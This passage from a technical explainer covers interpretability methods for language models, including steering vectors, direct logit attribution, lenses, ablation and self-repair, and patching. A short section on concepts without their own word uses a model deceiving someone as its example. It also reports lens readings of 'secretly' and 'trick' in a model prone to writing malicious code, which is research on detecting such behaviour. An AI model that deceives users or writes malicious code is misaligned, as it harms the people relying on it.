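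Hewitt does not accept this distinction, because he sees no reason to call mean differences or autoencoder features more natural than trained vectors. He points out that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object. He also argues that trained vectors steer better and damage the text less, citing earlier studies and his companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. He concedes that some definition of naturalness might exclude his counterexamples, and asks those who rely on the distinction to supply one.

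His results show that steering success alone cannot establish what a direction represents. But he built his vectors to have these properties, so the results leave open how often mean differences mislead in this way. It is also doubtful that better steering makes a vector more natural, since a direction could be very effective because the model never uses it on ordinary text.

The measurements by Ong and colleagues give some support to the first claim for ordinary contrastive vectors. They stopped each range of strengths where the text began to degenerate. Within those ranges, the scores changed almost linearly with strength, so a longer push gave roughly more of the same effect. But they added only one vector at a time, so their data cannot show whether contrastive vectors add up as the second claim requires. Hewitt cites two studies that had difficulty steering for several concepts at once,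 though both also offer ways to improve the results.

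## Direct logit attribution: what it measures and what it misses

Unlike steering, which changes a model's computation, direct logit attribution analyses a finished run. It uses simple algebra to divide a word's score among the model's components. Most mistakes come from assuming that a component's share is how much of the answer it caused.

### The derivation

The derivation starts from Elhage and colleagues' description of the residual stream, in which the final activation is a sum, $x = \sum_i C_i$. Here $C_i$ is the output of component $i$: the token embedding, an attention head or a feed-forward block. Suppose that the model normalises $x$ as Llama does, by dividing it by the root mean square $S$ of its coordinates. (The learned rescaling can be merged into the unembedding.) If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the unembedding columns of two candidate words, the difference between their logits is

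$$\text{logit}_a - \text{logit}_b = \frac{(u_a-u_b)\cdot x}{S} = \sum_i \frac{(u_a-u_b)\cdot C_i}{S}.$$

Each term on the right is the direct effect of one component, with $S$ held at the value it had in this run.

For example, take a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", with "Paris" and "Rome" as the two candidates. In this simplified model, with invented numbers, activations have two coordinates, there are four components, and the "Paris" column minus the "Rome" column is (3, −0.5).

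| Component, in order | Output | Product with (3, −0.5) | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| First attention head | (1.3, −0.2) | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| Second attention head | (−0.5, 0.2) | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Feed-forward block | (1.0, 1.2) | 2.4 | +1.2 |
| Sum | (2.0, 2.0) | 5.0 | +2.5 |

The root mean square of (2, 2) is 2, so each direct effect is half the product. A logit difference of 2.5 makes "Paris" about 12 times as probable as "Rome".

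The result depends on the comparison word. A head that raises the scores of all French cities equally has a large direct effect on the score difference between "Paris" and "Rome" but none on the difference between "Paris" and "Lyon".

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues measured direct effects while tracing the circuit, or set of components, that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few late heads, which they called name movers, had large direct effects favoring "Mary" over "John". These heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence. Other heads in the circuit affect the output indirectly, by influencing which name the name movers copy, so finding them required interventions.

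### Lenses and gradients

Several other methods also connect internal activations to words. The oldest is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, published in 2020. It sends the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ straight to the end of the model:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, this is equivalent to asking which token the model would produce if every later block added nothing.

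The logit lens covers the whole vocabulary and everything written so far, whereas direct logit attribution covers chosen words and one component at a time. The two also normalise differently. After the first attention head in the example, the direct effects add up to 2.1. The logit lens gives 3.7 at the same point, because the partial activation is shorter and the lens divides by its root mean square of 1.14 instead of 2. (Researchers have also tried using the logit lens to predict which directions will steer well, which is covered later.)

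The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe it as often brittle. Their tuned lens adds a linear map and an offset for each layer, trained so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final one. However, a map that predicts the final answer well may not show what the model is computing in intermediate steps.

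Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the later layers into account in another way. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how much each coordinate of a final activation changes after a small change to each coordinate of an earlier one, with all the layers in between running as usual. For each layer the researchers computed

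$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

the average over 1,000 prompts, over token positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ before the usual normalisation and unembedding. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, meaning that the later layers pass the activation on unchanged.

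Suppose later heads always cancel 90% of whatever lies along one direction. The logit lens counts content along that direction in full. In the Jacobian, the original content contributes 1 and the cancellation contributes −0.9, so the J-lens counts only a tenth of it. Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens can also detect words the model might output several tokens later.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". It switched to the next piece of the word being copied only in the last few layers. The tuned lens tended to skip such intermediate steps and go directly to the output. The logit lens agreed closely with the J-lens in the last several layers but was less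 reliable in earlier ones.

The J-lens is still an approximation. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a Jacobian describes changes only near one activation, while the lens averages Jacobians from many contexts and applies the result everywhere. The readings are also poor in some layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they are informative from roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

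Gradient-based input attribution identifies which words of the prompt mattered. It scores each input token using the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that token's embedding, often multiplied by the embedding itself. It might show that "Eiffel" mattered most, but not which attention head used it.

### What single neurons write

The J-lens can also be applied to the output of a single neuron, one of the thousands of units in a feed-forward block. A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, and the J-lens can show which words that vector promotes. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this with open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

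For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. These contexts have almost nothing in common, and an automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John, so the connection is clear only from what the neuron writes to the residual stream.

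Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Many researchers had given up on single neurons because they activate on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This gives some support to the logit lens's assumption that layers share coordinates, at least for neurons' outputs.

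Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented related concepts. So a neuron that clearly raises the logit for "John" may be only one of many contributors to the answer, and switching it off may change little.

### From a component's share to its effect

In the Eiffel Tower example, the first attention head directly contributed +2.0 to the total logit difference of 2.5. If its full causal effect is also 2.0, removing it should reduce the logit difference to 0.5. This prediction assumes that the normalisation stays fixed, that no later component depends on the head's output, and that no later component compensates for its absence.

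Ablation tests the prediction by replacing the head's output and running the rest of the model again. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output, and resample ablation with the head's output on unrelated text.

#### Fixed normalisation

If we remove the first head and change nothing else, the final activation in the example is (0.7, 2.2). Its root mean square is 1.63 rather than 2, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining logit difference is 0.61 instead of 0.5.

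Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the general formula. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then with no other response from the model

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

When the divisor shrinks, the first term amplifies everything the other components wrote. Even a ratio of 1.02 raises a logit of 15 by 0.3, which may be as large as the head's own direct effect.

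The divisor usually does shrink. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They suggest that when a head strongly promotes the correct word, its output often points in the same direction as the outputs of other components, so removing it shortens the activation vector. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head had been promoting that word.

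Across many layers and several models, the change in normalisation compensated for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, and they treat the result as a rough indication of size.

#### Indirect effects

In the example, the feed-forward block might contribute its +1.2 only because the first head had written information about France. Removing the head would then eliminate both contributions, a total of 3.2, and the model would prefer "Rome". The head's share of 2.0 would therefore underestimate its total effect.

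A component with almost no direct effect can also matter, as the two layer-7 heads did in the film-review experiment. This is why early components often seem unimportant in an attribution.

#### Later compensation

Now suppose that ablating the first head lowers the logit difference by only 0.7, from 2.5 to 1.8. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

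The logit difference changes by −0.7 and the head's direct effect changes by −2.0, so self-repair is −0.7 − (−2.0) = 1.3. This assumes that the replacement output has no direct effect, which is approximately true of resample ablation.

The formula computes a remainder, so its result includes the change in normalisation and everything that later components do differently. If later components depend on the head and work worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage, the remainder can be negative. A self-repair of zero could therefore mean that nothing else changed, or that breakage and compensation cancelled out.

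Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads in several model families. Their main experiment resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B and averaged the results over a million tokens of the model's training text. Ablating many of the heads, mostly those in later layers, had a smaller effect than their direct effect implied. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablation still caused a small but noticeable loss.

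Individual results varied widely around these averages. On some tokens the model barely compensated for the ablation, and on others it compensated so much that the correct word scored higher than before. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that showed no clear relationship to the effect of ablating it.

Part of the compensation comes from neurons that normally cancel part of the head's effect. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few such neurons can have a large effect. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the last feed-forward block made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect, although the block has 11,008 neurons. The neurons responsible differ between prompts. In a similar test on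 Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many components detect whether a task still needs doing, and the first one able to do it also outputs a signal that the task is done. GPT-2 small's "backup" name movers fit this description because they start to copy names when they receive the activation that the ordinary name movers normally read. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have substitutes.

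### A large direct effect without any influence

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head whose direct effects are misleading for a different reason. They studied a model with four layers and 512 coordinates per activation. To follow what happens to a head's output $b$ after the head has written it, they measured how much of it the activation $a$ contains at each later point:

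$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and 0 means that it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output.

The removal depends on what the first head wrote. When the researchers hid its output from the six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91. They interpret this as memory management, in which the first head writes information for the second layer to use and later heads remove it to make room.

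Direct logit attribution lists the early head and the six later heads separately. If the early head's output happens to point towards a word's unembedding column, the early head gets a large positive direct effect on that word, and the later heads get negative ones. Across ordinary training text, the early head's direct effect and that of the later heads had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the later heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's direct effect on the choice between the model's two most likely words.

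Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts to exploit this. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The early head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". If it used the sentence to choose the word, changing its input should change its direct effect. The researchers replaced its input with 300 unrelated texts, and its direct effect hardly changed. The same replacement greatly affected the four heads with the largest direct effects on each prompt.

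So the head was adding nearly the same amount towards "bottom" whatever the text was about. The attribution correctly measured what the head added, but it was not evidence that the head had computed the answer. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, since a constant push towards one word then tends to cancel out. They tested one head in one small model, so their result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

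### Newer explanations of self-repair

Research from 2026 has changed the explanation of self-repair more than the practical advice. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already opposing it in the normal model, and that ablation only releases that opposition.

To test this, they asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

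Instead of removing the core, they varied it gradually. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1, a core neuron has its normal activation. At 0 it is halfway between its values on the two statements, so it carries no information about which is true, and at −1 it has the value from the partner statement. If another component switched on only in an emergency, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. They found straight lines instead:

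$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $E$ is the component's contribution to the verdict, "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and $\gamma$ is a fixed slope. Of the 81 downstream neurons and other directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Among these, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

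This account fits the Eiffel Tower example well. Suppose the second attention head follows such a line, with an own part of +0.5 and a slope of −1.3. In the normal model it contributes 0.5 − 1.3 = −0.8. Without the first head's signal it contributes +0.5. This change of 1.3 explains all of the self-repair, leaving normalisation aside. Direct logit attribution shows the −0.8 in the normal run, but not that this value depends on the +2.0 above it.

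The evidence is strongest for activations in the normal range, since the response levels off beyond a dose of −1. The components were also chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of opposing components may differ elsewhere. But a test on the name-copying task in GPT-2 small gave a similar result. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal.

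Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation. This does not necessarily contradict the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. The earlier figure was a share of a head's direct effect on ordinary text, while the newer one concerns how individual components respond to one or two neurons on a single task. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that earlier studies used direct logit attribution to identify compensation, and that this method becomes less accurate further from the output. That may be why those studies found compensating components only in late layers.

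Other results suggest that the opposition can arise through more than one route. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares removing a set of retrieval heads entirely with cutting only their direct connection to particular later heads. Heads that suppress copying increased their direct contribution when only the connection was cut, so they respond to the retrieval heads directly. Backup heads increased theirs after full removal but not after only the connection was cut, so they seem to respond to changes elsewhere in the computation. Both kinds of response could still follow a straight line, because Ahmad and colleagues' slope includes every route from the core to the component.

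Self-repair also means that ablating one component at a time can miss important ones. If either of two heads can supply "Paris", ablating only one has little effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes the main circuit first, then measures which remaining components have become important. A single number per component cannot fully describe its causal importance, because that depends on which other components are still working.

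### Concepts without a word of their own

Direct logit attribution needs an output word to attribute. This is simple when the model's answer is a single token, such as "Paris". A concept like deception is much harder to study this way because the model may never output its name. For example, a model that deceives someone about the capital of Australia writes "Sydney", and the score of "deceptive" need not rise at any point.

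Attributing the difference between the "Sydney" and "Canberra" scores shows which components promoted the false answer, but a model that had learned the wrong answer might use the same components. Adding up the scores of related words such as "lie" and "trick" does not help either if the model is unlikely to output any of them.

Another option is to replace the unembedding column with the weights $w$ of a linear probe for the concept. The activation at the probe's layer is also a sum, so the score divides exactly:

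$$w^\top h_\ell = \sum_{i\ \text{before}\ \ell} w^\top C_i.$$

If the probe reads the activation before normalisation, attribution has no divisor to hold fixed. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces a toxicity probe for this reason. But the result explains only the probe's score, so if the probe detects a template or a keyword, attribution will find the components that supply that template or keyword.

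The J-lens relaxes the requirement somewhat, since it identifies words that the model might say in some context. In Gurnee and colleagues' safety tests, it detected "panic", "fake" and "fictional" when the output contained nothing similar. It also detected "secretly" and "trick" in a model prone to writing malicious code. The basic version still works only for concepts that correspond to a single token.

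The absence of a word is weak evidence that the model is not using the concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word depended on recognising the past tense. When they asked it to continue the text, it used the tense correctly, but "past" never appeared in the J-lens. When they instead asked it when the events took place, "past" appeared while it read the same passage.

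### Causal checks

Activation patching is often a more informative check than ablation, because the researcher chooses what to put in place of the original activation. In the Eiffel Tower example it would work like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt about the Eiffel Tower and record the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", which is 2.5.
2. Run it on the same sentence about the Colosseum, record the difference (say −2.3), and store the first attention head's output.
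3. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt again with the stored output in place of the head's own.
4. Record the new difference, say 1.0.

The patch moved the difference by 1.5 out of a possible 4.8, or 31%. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so this figure mostly reflects the head's role in carrying information about the landmark. Copying the head's output in the opposite direction, from the Eiffel Tower run to the Colosseum run, tests whether that output is enough to restore "Paris".

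The patch lowered the difference by more than the 0.7 from ablation because it both removed a signal and supplied one that favours "Rome". In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, a full swap is a dose of −1, while the doses for zero and mean ablation vary from prompt to prompt. Two studies that ablate the same head in different ways may therefore disagree about its importance even if neither made a mistake.

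Ablation, like strong steering, can also produce activations that no real text would cause. To limit this, Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed. They also suggest path patching, which changes a component's output only for selected later components and so can separate its direct effect from its indirect ones.

These checks remain useful for finding circuits despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda note that circuit analysis only has to sort components into important and unimportant, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Underestimating a head's importance by half would seldom change the classification of a very important head, but it could change that of a borderline one.

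Patching requires a separate run for every component tested, which becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the results from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients. If $C$ is a component's output on the original prompt, $C'$ its output on the other prompt, and $m$ the logit difference, the estimate is

$$\Delta m \approx (C'-C)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial C}.$$

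For the last component in the model, with the normalisation held fixed, the gradient is $(u_a-u_b)/S$, so the estimate equals the change in the component's direct effect. For earlier components, the gradient also passes through the later layers, so it includes indirect effects that direct logit attribution leaves out.

The approximation treats the later layers as if they were linear between $C$ and $C'$, which fails when the change is large. If a later neuron computes $\max(0, a-1)$ and the patch raises $a$ from 0.5 to 3, the neuron's output rises from 0 to 2. But the gradient at 0.5 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change. Researchers can catch false alarms by running a real patch on the components with the largest estimates. They also have to patch some components with estimates near zero to catch omissions like this one.

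## Why the direction that detects a concept best may not steer it best

A linear probe's weights define a direction, and pushing a model's activations along it can change the concept that the probe detects. This often changes the concept less than pushing along the mean difference does, even when the probe is the better detector. A two-coordinate example shows how this can happen.

### An example with two coordinates

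Suppose activations have two coordinates. Let the mean difference between positive and negative reviews, and the covariance of the activations within each class, be

$$\Delta\mu = (2, 0), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 3\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first coordinate is 2 higher on average for positive reviews than for negative ones. The second has the same average in both classes, so by itself it carries no information about sentiment. Within each class, however, it rises and falls with the first. For instance, the first coordinate might respond to both praise and emotional language of any kind, while the second responds only to emotional language.

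The Fisher discriminant $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, scaled to length one, is (0.8, −0.6). Its negative weight on the second coordinate cancels noise. Subtracting three quarters of the second coordinate from the first leaves the class averages 2 apart but lowers the variance within each class from 4 to 1.75. The AUROC is therefore about 0.86 along the Fisher direction, versus 0.76 along the mean difference.

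Suppose the later layers read only the first coordinate. A push of length 1 along the mean difference raises that coordinate by 1. The same push along the Fisher direction raises it by only 0.8 and lowers the second coordinate by 0.6, which does not affect the later layers. A detector is more accurate when it accounts for how emotional a review is, but making the review less emotional does not make it more positive.

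Sadeghi and Becker explain the difference with a result that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014 for brain imaging. Multiplying the Fisher direction by the covariance of all the activations gives back the mean difference, up to a scale factor. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, that covariance is $\Sigma$ with 1 added to the top left entry, and

$$\begin{pmatrix}5 & 3\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\ -0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.2\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

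The Fisher direction is a recipe for measuring the concept, and the mean difference describes how the activations change when the concept is present.

The mean difference does not always steer better. If the later layers also subtracted three quarters of the second coordinate from the first, pushing along the Fisher direction would change the result by 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25, while pushing along the mean difference would change it by only 1. Finding out which case applies requires steering along both directions and measuring the effect, because the statistics of the activations contain no information about what later layers do.

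### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

Two studies from 2023 had already pointed towards the mean difference. Li, Patel and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Intervention*, and Marks and Tegmark, in their work on true and false statements, found that it can steer better than a trained probe. Each compared two fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker instead varied the direction continuously between the two extremes, using

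$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for the covariance, and as $\lambda$ grows, $w_\lambda$ turns towards the mean difference. They measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance per coordinate within a class. In the two-coordinate example $\tau$ is 4, and $\lambda = \tau$ gives the direction (0.94, −0.35), with an AUROC of 0.82 and 94% of the mean difference's steering effect.

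They tested 14 such directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, at a layer a little before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they measured how far steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer to TruthfulQA questions relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they cut each Yelp review off after 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was" and measured the odds of positive against negative words. They compared all directions at the same small side effect on encyclopedia sentences, between 0.001 and 0.003 nats.

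The best probes were near $\lambda = \tau$ in all six combinations of model and concept, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The best steering directions were much closer to the mean difference, at $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe had 99% to 111% of the mean difference's effect, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better.

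The mean difference itself was a much worse detector, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. In Gemma it barely separated true from false answers (0.60) or positive from negative reviews (0.63), yet steering with it clearly changed the model's output in both cases.

A simple calculation explains much of the truthfulness result. Suppose that only the part of a push along the mean difference has any effect. The direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as one along the mean difference. The calculation predicts 33% of the mean difference's effect in both Qwen and Gemma. The measured figures were 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma, so in Gemma the rest of the push must have contributed too.

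#### Matched texts

One weakness of the sentiment result is that the directions came from probes run on the first 120 words of a review, while steering acted on the shortened version with the added phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the comparison with matching texts. The table gives the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
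|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 25 | 19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 64 | 130 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 79 | 34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 100 | 54 |

With matched texts, sentiment looks much more like truthfulness. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. Much of that advantage therefore came from the mismatch between texts. The 130% for Gemma is mostly due to a weaker mean difference. Matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the truthfulness prompt, which reduced the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19 nats.

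The best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best probes were, both in all six matched cases and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all.

The size of the gap is much less consistent. A third concept was whether the model is unable to answer a question correctly. On questions where the model was unsure, steering with the probe direction added 73% to 100% as many "I don't know" answers as steering with the mean difference. So a probe direction may steer adequately, but its AUROC doesn't guarantee that it will.

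### A mean difference that pushes the wrong way

The mean difference is not always the better choice either. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B-it about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two perfectly. The mean difference between the two groups of activations also separated them perfectly. But when the researchers added it to make the model treat a question as being about something invented, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

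The researchers attribute the failure to a mechanism that copies the name in the question into the answer. There may also be a simpler reason. Without steering, the model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things, so steering towards the average activation for those questions pushes the model towards a state in which it usually makes something up. The steering vector came from contrasting two kinds of question, whereas contrastive steering normally uses examples with and without the behaviour itself.

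Galeone and colleagues found that their detection direction steered the model better after they rotated it 15° towards a refusal direction. They built both directions from the unembedding. For the refusal direction, they averaged the columns for words that open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for words that open an ordinary answer. For the detection direction, they used cautious openers such as "Unfortunately". Pushing along the original detection direction lowered the share of made-up answers only to about 40%. With the rotated direction, the model refused 73% and 60% of questions in two new sets about invented things, with 1.8% false refusals.

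The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to both this detection direction (cosine similarity 0.12) and the mean difference (−0.06). *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for personal values in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes that detect emphasis on a value had cosine similarities of only 0.01 to 0.09 with the contrast directions that produced that emphasis.

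It is easy to read too much into such angles, because in a space with thousands of coordinates many different directions can separate the same two groups. Galeone and colleagues' two detection directions were both nearly perfect, but their cosine similarity was just 0.11. For another behaviour, wrapping data in code-formatting marks, a single direction taken from the unembedding both detected the marks and removed them from every answer, even though it was nearly at right angles to the mean difference for that behaviour. The researchers had hoped that the angle between the detection and control directions might predict which behaviours can be steered, but concluded that it does not.

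### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked for a better predictor and found one in the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier activation. His Linear Accessibility Profile records three numbers at each layer:

- the logit-lens accuracy, which is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next word first;
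- the probe gap, which is how much this accuracy improves when a small trained neural network corrects the activation first;
- the sensitivity, which is how strongly the later layers amplify a small random push.

Most of the predictive power comes from the first number. Billa initially tested it on Gemma-2-2B with five kinds of prompt, including sums and sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". For each kind, he chose a target answer, took the average activation of prompts with that answer, and subtracted the average activation of prompts with other answers. He then measured how much adding the resulting vector raised the target's probability.

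A trained logistic probe exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer for all five kinds of prompt, but steering at early layers had no effect. The layer where the probe was most accurate could therefore be a poor place to steer. For the sequences, steering there raised the probability of "November" by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. For arithmetic, steering at the probe's most accurate layer was nearly as effective as steering at the best layer (0.113 compared with 0.130).

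When Billa excluded the last layer and steered at the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy, he got at least 99.6% of the best possible effect in all five cases. When he included the last layer, it had the highest accuracy for geography, but steering there had almost no effect. Using the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, led to worse choices in four of the five cases because it could decode answers at layers where steering did not yet work well.

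All these experiments used mean differences as steering vectors, so they do not compare a probe's direction with another. They show that a probe's accuracy can also be a poor guide to which layer to steer.

#### Which concepts can be steered

Billa then wrote 25 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". Across the 24 sets with usable steering results, a set's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Accuracy in Qwen-1.5B also predicted steering in Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.85, so researchers can use a small model to screen concepts for a larger one.

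His explanation treats the model's output stage as roughly linear. If $C$ stands for the final normalisation and unembedding, $h$ for an activation and $d$ for the steering vector, then

$$C(h+d) \approx C(h) + C(d).$$

Steering works when $C(d)$ gives the target word a high score. Computing this score is in effect direct logit attribution, with the steering vector as an additional component.

From the first two numbers in the profile Billa derives three regimes:

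1. If even the neural network cannot recover the answer, the concept is not yet in the activation, and no steering method will work.
2. If the neural network recovers the answer but the logit lens does not, the concept is present in a form that the output stage cannot use directly. The mean difference fails, but a nonlinear method might succeed.
3. If the logit lens recovers the answer, the mean difference works.

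Billa steered only with mean differences, so only the predictions about that method have experimental support. His description of the second regime as "nonlinearly encoded" is also doubtful. His logistic probes were accurate at those layers, and in one case the tuned lens, which is linear apart from the normalisation, raised accuracy from 26% to 70%. The information may be linearly encoded but not aligned with the unembedding.

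The rank correlations also somewhat overstate how closely steering effect follows logit-lens accuracy. Concepts with an accuracy near zero hardly responded to steering, and these easily predicted cases raise the correlation. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Accuracy and steering effect also both rise towards the end of the network. When Billa controlled for layer in the first five sets of prompts, the correlation was 0.51.

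Two concepts did not fit the pattern. For odd and even numbers, the logit lens was right 27% of the time, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. When Billa multiplied the steering vector by the unembedding, "odd" ranked below 13,000th in the vocabulary.

The other exception was gender, with an accuracy of 50%. Billa says steering had a weak effect because "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for an increase. But his discussion gives the effect as 0.012, while his table gives it as 0.151. If the table is right, gender responded to steering about as well as most concepts with similar accuracy.

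#### Why some concepts steer in the middle

Researchers usually steer at the middle layers, and Billa argues that this fails for factual concepts. He used a steering vector to try to change Gemma-2-2B's answers from "London" to "Paris". The vector had no effect at the middle layer, but at layer 22 of 26 the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Similarly, in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering failed at layer 8 of 16 but worked at layer 13.

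For other concepts, steering works well in the middle layers. Sadeghi and Becker found that the mean difference for truthfulness had its largest effect at layer 10 of 32 in Llama, 14 of 32 in Qwen and 21 of 48 in Gemma. It had almost no effect in the last layers of Llama and Gemma. The effect on sentiment grew over roughly the first half of each network, then levelled off in Llama, kept growing in Qwen and declined somewhat in Gemma. In Billa's test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, steering refusal worked from the middle layer onwards.

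These results are compatible if steering can work in two ways. A vector can directly raise the score of a particular word, which works best near the end of the model because few later blocks can change or cancel the effect. It can also change what later layers compute, which works only if enough layers remain. The logit lens measures only the first effect, and every correct answer in Billa's main experiments was a single word. Truthfulness and refusal don't correspond to a single word, so a logit-lens accuracy of zero at a middle layer is a poor reason to avoid steering there. This explanation is an interpretation, since neither study separated the two effects.

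### Probes limited to directions with an effect

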